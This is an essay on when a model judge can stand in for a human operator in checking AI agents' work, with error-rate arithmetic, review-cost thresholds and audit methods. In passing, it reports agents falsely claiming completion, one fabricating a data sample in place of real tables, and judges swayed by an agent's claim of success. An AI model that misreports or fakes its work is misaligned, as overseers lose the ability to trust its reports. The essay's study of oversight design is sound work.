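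Whether the result is what the operator wanted is a different question, because a judge can't be more right about that than the operator. If the shop's owner understands that prices may be a day old and says this is fine, a judge that disagrees is wrong, however carefully it read the code. The judge can learn to predict the owner's answers from past decisions, and might become very good at it.

Most real verdicts mix the two questions, because what people say they want depends on what they know. The owner who asked for payment retries would presumably have changed their mind on learning that customers might pay twice. The stale prices also involve both questions. A model can find out that the cache refreshes only at midnight, probably more reliably than an owner who tries one purchase and sees a fast checkout, but only the owner can say whether the outdated prices matter.

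An owner who approves the new checkout without knowing that its cache can serve old prices hasn't decided that those prices are acceptable. If a judge correctly predicts this approval, it will match the owner's review, but customers will still pay the wrong price. It would be more useful for the judge to predict what the owner would say after learning how the cache works. If the judge is unsure, it can explain the cache to the owner and ask.

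## When a model's verdict can replace the operator's

Asking the operator takes time, and leaving the decision to a judge lets some bad work through. Which is worse depends on how much of the accepted work is wrong, how many of the faults the operator would catch, and how much damage those faults would do. The arithmetic below gives a rough answer, but its inputs are illustrative, and operators will need to replace them with figures from their own work.

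### How much of the accepted work is wrong

Suppose that 70% of the jobs that reach the judge are complete. The judge passes 39.9% of the incomplete jobs and rejects 1.8% of the complete ones. Out of all jobs, it wrongly passes 0.30 × 0.399 = 0.1197 and rightly passes 0.70 × 0.982 = 0.6874. The share of passed work that is wrong is therefore

q = 0.1197 / (0.1197 + 0.6874) = 14.8%

About one in seven of the jobs marked complete is not.

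The two error rates are Im's published figures for GPT-4.1-mini, but Im reported them as shares of all runs. That judge passed about 92% of the failed runs, which would raise q to 29%. Passing about 40% of failed runs is still realistic for a newer judge. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), three models judged whether code changes by 35 agents resolved the reported problems. The models could read the problem and the code but couldn't run anything. GPT-6 Sol accepted a median of 40.0% of the changes that had failed the tests, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted about 66%. In *TeamBench* (2026), where one agent checks another's work, the checkers accepted 49.4% of incomplete work and rejected 6.6% of valid work. If 70% of the work were complete, those rates would give a q of 18.5%.

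q depends on the agent as much as on the judge. With the same judge, q falls to 4.3% if 90% of the jobs are complete and rises to 38% if only 40% are. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), a model checked finished customer-service jobs from tau2-bench's retail tasks, about 40% of which were correct. It rejected 83 of the 137 failed jobs and 16 of the 92 correct ones. It therefore let through about 39% of the failures, almost the same rate as in the example, but about 42% of the work it accepted was wrong because most of the jobs had failed to begin with. If an operator finds few faults in accepted work, the reason may be a good agent rather than a good judge.

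### When the loop runs until the judge accepts

In a loop, the agent may finish the job before the judge passes it by mistake. Let p be the chance that the agent finishes an unfinished job in one iteration, and f the chance that the judge passes the job if it is still unfinished. Assume for now that finished work stays finished and that the judge's errors are independent. There are three possible results of an iteration:

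- With probability p, the agent finishes the job. The judge may reject it a few times, but the loop can now stop only on finished work.
- With probability (1 − p)f, the job is unfinished and the judge passes it, so the loop stops too early.
- With probability (1 − p)(1 − f), the job is unfinished and the judge rejects it, so the loop is back where it started.

If W is the chance that the loop eventually stops on unfinished work, then

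W = (1 − p)f + (1 − p)(1 − f)W

and solving for W gives

W = (1 − p)f / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The result changes if the judge repeats its errors on the same job. In the extreme case, it gives an unfinished job the same verdict every time, and for a share f of jobs that verdict is "complete". The loop then stops too early only if the job belongs to that share and the agent doesn't finish it in the first iteration, so W = (1 − p)f. The table compares the two cases for an agent with p = 0.2, which needs five iterations on average.

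| Chance that the judge passes unfinished work (f) | Chance of stopping too early, independent errors | Chance of stopping too early, repeating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 39.9% | 61% | 32% |
| 10% | 29% | 8% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

If a judge wrongly passes a job 10% of the time when it checks unfinished work (f = 10%), and its errors are independent, the loop stops too early on more than a quarter of jobs. Reducing that share to below 5% requires an f of about 1.3%. With a more capable agent that finishes half of the remaining jobs in each iteration, a judge with an f of 10% stops the loop too early on only 9% of jobs.

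Real judges are probably closer to the repeating case. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of Im's runs. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), models checked answers that agents had based on the output of software tools. For three kinds of misleading output, the checkers accepted the same false answer 30 times out of 30, but 0 times out of 30 when the misleading wording was made clearer. Their errors came from the evidence, not from chance. But an agent in a loop changes that evidence as it works, so a judge that correctly rejected the third version of a job may still wrongly accept the fourth.

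False rejections also repeat. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that models had written to check agents' work. Between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections, depending on the model, came from programs that rejected everything submitted for their task. Operators can catch such a program before the loop starts if they have one example of good work to run it on.

An agent can also break work it has already finished, a risk the formula leaves out. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that in its main tests, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in a successful run came after the first correct version of the code, and that later edits sometimes broke it. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 runs and tested the code at intermediate points. Changes made after the agent's own tests had passed broke more solutions than they repaired for DeepSeek-V4-Flash,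 but repaired more than they broke for Qwen3.6-27B, particularly in one of the two harnesses. A judge that rejects finished work can therefore lead the agent to break it. Saving each version removes some of that risk, because the harness can return to an earlier one.

*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) shows what happens with real code when work stops as soon as an answer is accepted. Two small models retried programming tasks until their code passed a set of visible tests, and a final set of tests then graded the result. Of the answers that passed the visible tests, 25 of 69 from one model and 11 of 62 from the other failed the final ones. For the first model, 17 of the 54 answers accepted at the first attempt were wrong, compared with 8 of the 15 accepted later. That fits the formula, in which retries give wrong answers more chances to be accepted.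 For the second model, however, the later answers were no worse (2 of 13 were wrong, compared with 9 of 49 at the first attempt), and all of these numbers are small. The acceptance check here was a set of tests, so the problem isn't limited to model judges.

### When a person's review pays for itself

Adding a human review to the judge's verdict pays when

q × h × L > c

Here q is the share of passed work that is wrong, h is the share of faults a reviewer catches, L is the loss avoided by catching one, and c is the cost of a review. With q = 0.148, h = 0.6 and c = $20, a review saves money on average only if L is more than 20 / (0.148 × 0.6), or about $225. An owner who reviews every job therefore loses money if a typical fault costs the shop $50, but saves money if it costs $1,000.

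The mistake cost above which human review is worthwhile depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. People who had a few minutes per item in Wen's experiments caught roughly 53% to 70% of wrong answers from models not yet trained for approval, so 0.6 is a reasonable catch rate for an attentive reviewer. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the threshold rises to about $1,000. The threshold also rises when the model judge is more accurate. If only 1% of the work it passes is wrong, an attentive review at $20 is worthwhile only when a mistake costs more than about $3,300.

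L counts only the loss that a review can still prevent, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, rejecting a finished job may leave earlier refunds in place. If a reviewer spots a wrong $500 payment after it has left the bank and can recover $100 of it, L is $100.

The inequality also leaves out the good work that a reviewer wrongly rejects and the delay to everything else. But the only benefit of review it includes is finding faults. An operator who looks at a first version may discover a new requirement, which is useful even if the agent made no mistake.

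The same comparison applies to a model check. The check Zhang and colleagues tested added less than one cent per job and lowered the share of all jobs that ended in a false pass by 36 percentage points. If running the model were the only cost, the check would save money whenever a false pass cost the company more than about two cents. They note that this excludes the cost of holding back correct work. The check held back about one correct job for every five bad ones, so it would still be worthwhile unless delaying a good job cost more than five times as much as accepting a bad one. That is a strong case for using a model to screen the work, even where its approval shouldn't be final.

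### What has to be in place

A model's verdict can replace the operator's when the written condition covers what the operator wants, the judge can see the resulting state, someone has measured the judge's false-pass rate on similar work, and the operator can undo a mistake. These conditions keep q and L low and make it possible to know q.

If the written condition is incomplete, a better judge may not lower q at all. Suppose 10% of the jobs that satisfy the condition are still not what the operator wanted. Even a perfect judge of the condition will then be wrong about at least 10% of the work it passes. An audit against the same condition will not reveal these errors.

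A judge that can inspect the result has a better chance of keeping down f, the share of failures it passes. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested a model that explores an application before deciding how to check an agent's work. On a set of Android tasks, this model passed 7.7% of the failures, compared with 15.4% for a judge built on a model that reads images. On desktop tasks, the figures were 13.9% and 27.9%.

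But access doesn't guarantee that the judge will look. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an agent that should have analysed a company's employee and salary tables but made up a 12-row sample instead. A judge with tools counted the rows in the real tables, found about 300,000 in one of them, and scored the work 25 for completeness. When the experimenters told the judge that the work was complete, it looked only at the sample and scored the work 95. Harnesses should therefore keep the agent's claim of success out of the judge's instructions.

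The judge's choice of evidence also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the worker did not use, because the two can agree while relying on the same outdated source. At the shop, a judge that looked up prices in the agent's new cache would find that checkout charged the right amount, even if the cached prices were outdated. To catch that error, it would have to check the original price list.

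A false-pass rate measured on other work can be far off. In Li's study, GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of the failed changes from one agent and 69% of those from another. The judges tended to accept more of the failures from more capable agents, even on the same tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. This is an association among existing agents, and the tests that defined failure were imperfect. Still, operators have reason to measure the rate again when they upgrade the agent, even if they keep the same judge. When Li used error rates from old versions to correct the judged success rates of new ones, the average error in the comparison between versions grew from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

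Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. If an agent renames holiday photos and the owner keeps the originals, the owner doesn't need to measure the model's false-pass rate. For an agent that emails every customer, even a rate of 1% may be too high.

### A migration, a refund and a page design

A code migration with a full test suite comes closest to meeting all four conditions. One good use Anthropic gives for its goal command is having an agent keep migrating a module to a new interface until everything compiles and the tests pass. The old program defines most of what the new one should do, the tests run on the resulting code, and developers can restore the previous version. They can also estimate the false-pass rate by planting small faults and counting how many the tests miss, a method called mutation analysis.

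For this task, the tests should determine whether the work is finished, and a model should look for problems they could miss, such as placeholders that do nothing. The operator doesn't have to approve each iteration. Releasing the result to users is a larger step that deserves a separate decision, since the port of Bun passed its whole test suite and still had 19 known regressions. Someone should also confirm that the tests run. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), models checked other models' software, and the researchers' harness silently failed every test of a certain type. The researchers noticed only when the agent that wrote the software rejected the complaints.

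A check on a customer refund has to run before the agent pays, because a verdict at the end of the task comes too late to stop the payment. Im's checks ran before the agent acted, but they didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes when a model was the only checker. Refunds have a written policy and a database that software can inspect, so a program should handle whatever the company can express as a rule, such as whether the order exists, whether the customer has already had a refund, and whether the amount exceeds the price paid. A program can also compare the agent's actions with the request to find any that it didn't call for. Cao and colleagues used this comparison to check two kinds of violation their judge had reported, and it confirmed more than 89% of them.

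The model can then decide what the rules leave open, with a person reviewing payments above a set amount. With the illustrative inputs, that amount should be roughly $225. It drops to about $86 if 39% of the work the model accepts is wrong, as was the case with Zhang's judge. Small refunds can go through without individual review, but someone should still check a sample, because the same mistake repeated across thousands of customers may add up to a large loss.

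The customer's reaction is a poor substitute for these checks. In *GAUGE* (2026), one version of an agent completed none of its tasks because a step limit cut it off, but people who read the conversations gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.64 out of 7. Each reply had read as helpful. The loop arithmetic also understates the harm of false fails here, because a customer who is wrongly refused a refund has lost money and may not try again.

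A new page design fails the first condition, because the operator may not know what they want until they see it. The other conditions matter less here. A judge can open the page, and the shop can restore the old one in minutes, but neither helps predict whether the operator will like the new design. Since the operator is the authority on their own taste, their review would catch every design they don't want. If they would reject half of the pages a model passes, a $20 review is worthwhile when an unwanted design costs more than $40.

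A model can still save the owner from looking at broken pages. The nearest evidence is *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which classified the mistakes judges made on phone tasks. Some judges accepted a screen because it resembled the right one, and others overlooked part of the request or a constraint such as "cheapest". A judge of page designs should therefore have a checklist, with items such as whether every button works and whether the delivery charge appears before payment. The owner can then spend the review on the design itself.

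### Dividing the decision

Many jobs fall between these examples, and operators can share the decision with a model in several ways.

The operator can approve the completion condition before work starts, then leave the judge to check each iteration. Any missing requirement can then be caught before the agent builds on the omission. This takes one review per job, however many iterations follow. It won't catch errors in the work or preferences that the operator discovers only on seeing the result. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?*, human approval of the specification also limits what the checking models try to prove. In that study, between 0.7% and 2.3% of the tests those models wrote were wrong, mostly because the tests required behaviour that the specification left open. Approving the condition in advance works best when the judge applies only that condition.

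A more cautious operator can let the model reject work but not accept it, and review only what the model passes. In the retail jobs that Zhang and colleagues studied, this would have cut the number of jobs for a person to review from 229 to 130, and the share of failures among them from 60% to 42%. The operator may still notice failures that the model misses. The danger is that the model will reject good work without anyone seeing it. The model that Hu and colleagues tested as a judge on desktop tasks made no false passes but failed a quarter of the tasks that people had passed. Sending a job to the operator after a set number of consecutive rejections limits the money spent when the model repeats the same mistake.

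When there are too many jobs to review individually, someone can audit a random sample of the passes. If the auditor finds three wrong among 100, the best estimate of q is 3%, and the 95% interval (by Wilson's method) runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. An operator who can tolerate 10% can keep relying on the model's verdicts, but one who needs less than 5% can't yet tell whether q is low enough. Finding 12 wrong among 400 would narrow the interval to between 1.7% and 5.2%. If the auditor finds none wrong among 100, the interval still extends up to 3.7%.

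These intervals account for sampling error but not for faults that auditors miss. If auditors catch only 60% of faults, finding three suggests that there were about five, and the interval widens to 1.7% to 14%. *ANCHOR* (2026) audited a model that filters computer-use data. Its annotators judged 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts, which is a useful precaution, and agreed with the model on 87, giving an interval of 79.0% to 92.2%.

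The sample should be random, because people who pick jobs that look difficult may miss failures on easy ones. Advani found higher rates of false success on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after little exploration. The sample should also be recent, because Li's judges varied so much between agents. Once someone has measured how many failures a judge misses, the company should correct the quality it reports, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues for agents that handle transactions. If a judge detects one failure in five and flags 4% of jobs, all correctly, the true failure rate is about 20%.

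An operator learns from an audit whether to keep trusting the judge, usually after the sampled work has been delivered. Auditing therefore suits a steady stream of similar, reversible jobs. The shop has only one checkout to speed up, so it has no set of jobs to sample and must rely on tests or on a person checking the work.

Finally, the judge can refer uncertain cases to a person. VeriCUA abstains when its findings are inconclusive or when repeated checks disagree. It decided 82% of the Android tasks and was right about 95.1% of those. On the desktop tasks, it decided 78% and was right about 88.7%. People would have had to decide the rest, about a fifth of the tasks. Abstaining doesn't catch errors the judge makes with high confidence, such as those caused by a persuasive report from the agent.

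Claude Code's evaluator can return a verdict of "impossible", which should also go to a person. The operator may know a way round the obstacle or may decide to relax the condition. If the agent relaxed the condition itself, it would be changing what the operator asked for.

### Who checks the work in practice

The security company Trail of Bits combines several of these arrangements. Its *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* describes a joint project with OpenAI in which its engineers used Codex's goal command to search widely used open-source software for security bugs. They had Codex draft most goals from a threat model, a file that describes which attacks count. They also asked it to list the ways a model could satisfy the goal without doing all the work, and to rule them out before the run began. Codex tended to skip parts of the code even when told to read everything, so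 the engineers built a tool that records which lines Codex has read.

The condition had to be precise without being too narrow. When the engineers asked the agent only to "find bugs in" a named project, it couldn't tell when it was done and kept reporting inconsequential bugs. When they gave it the exact cause of a known bug and asked for similar ones, it found nothing. When they described the type of bug in one sentence, it found many. They reported nine of these, and the projects had fixed three by the time of writing. The engineers also didn't accept "no bugs found" as an ending. That makes sense if they believed there was more to find, but the agent can't meet such a goal if the code has no bug of that type.

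The engineer Kevin Valerio built a system to find security bugs in the programming language Rust. For each serious bug in the project's records, it starts a separate Codex session to look for another bug with the same cause. One model checks whether a candidate is a real security risk, and a different model then checks whether someone could demonstrate the problem under Rust's threat model. A candidate counts as a validated finding only if both models agree. If each model passed 40% of false candidates and their errors were independent, 16% would get past both, but if they made the same errors, 40% would.

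Trail of Bits leaves the final decision to people rather than to the judges. A person filters the validated findings, and the team submits only bugs that it has confirmed in the current code and that nobody has already reported. This check makes sense because a false report takes time that volunteer maintainers can't get back. All the Rust bugs the company submitted came through this process, including two that Rust has since patched. The account doesn't include how many candidates the judges or the person rejected, so we can't tell how much the human check added. The company also had an interest in presenting its partner's product well.

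*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that over the previous six months, OpenAI's researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It adds that the company's agents still need considerable steering, especially on complex tasks. The figure covers only successful tasks, and the interventions could have been corrections, new ideas or answers to a question, so it doesn't show how often a researcher overruled an agent's judgment that it had finished.

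OpenAI used a model to decide which of those tasks had succeeded, and left out the ones with uncertain outcomes. A few wrong verdicts would barely change a statistic drawn from many sessions. The company says people still judge which research results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, where one wrong verdict could do far more harm.
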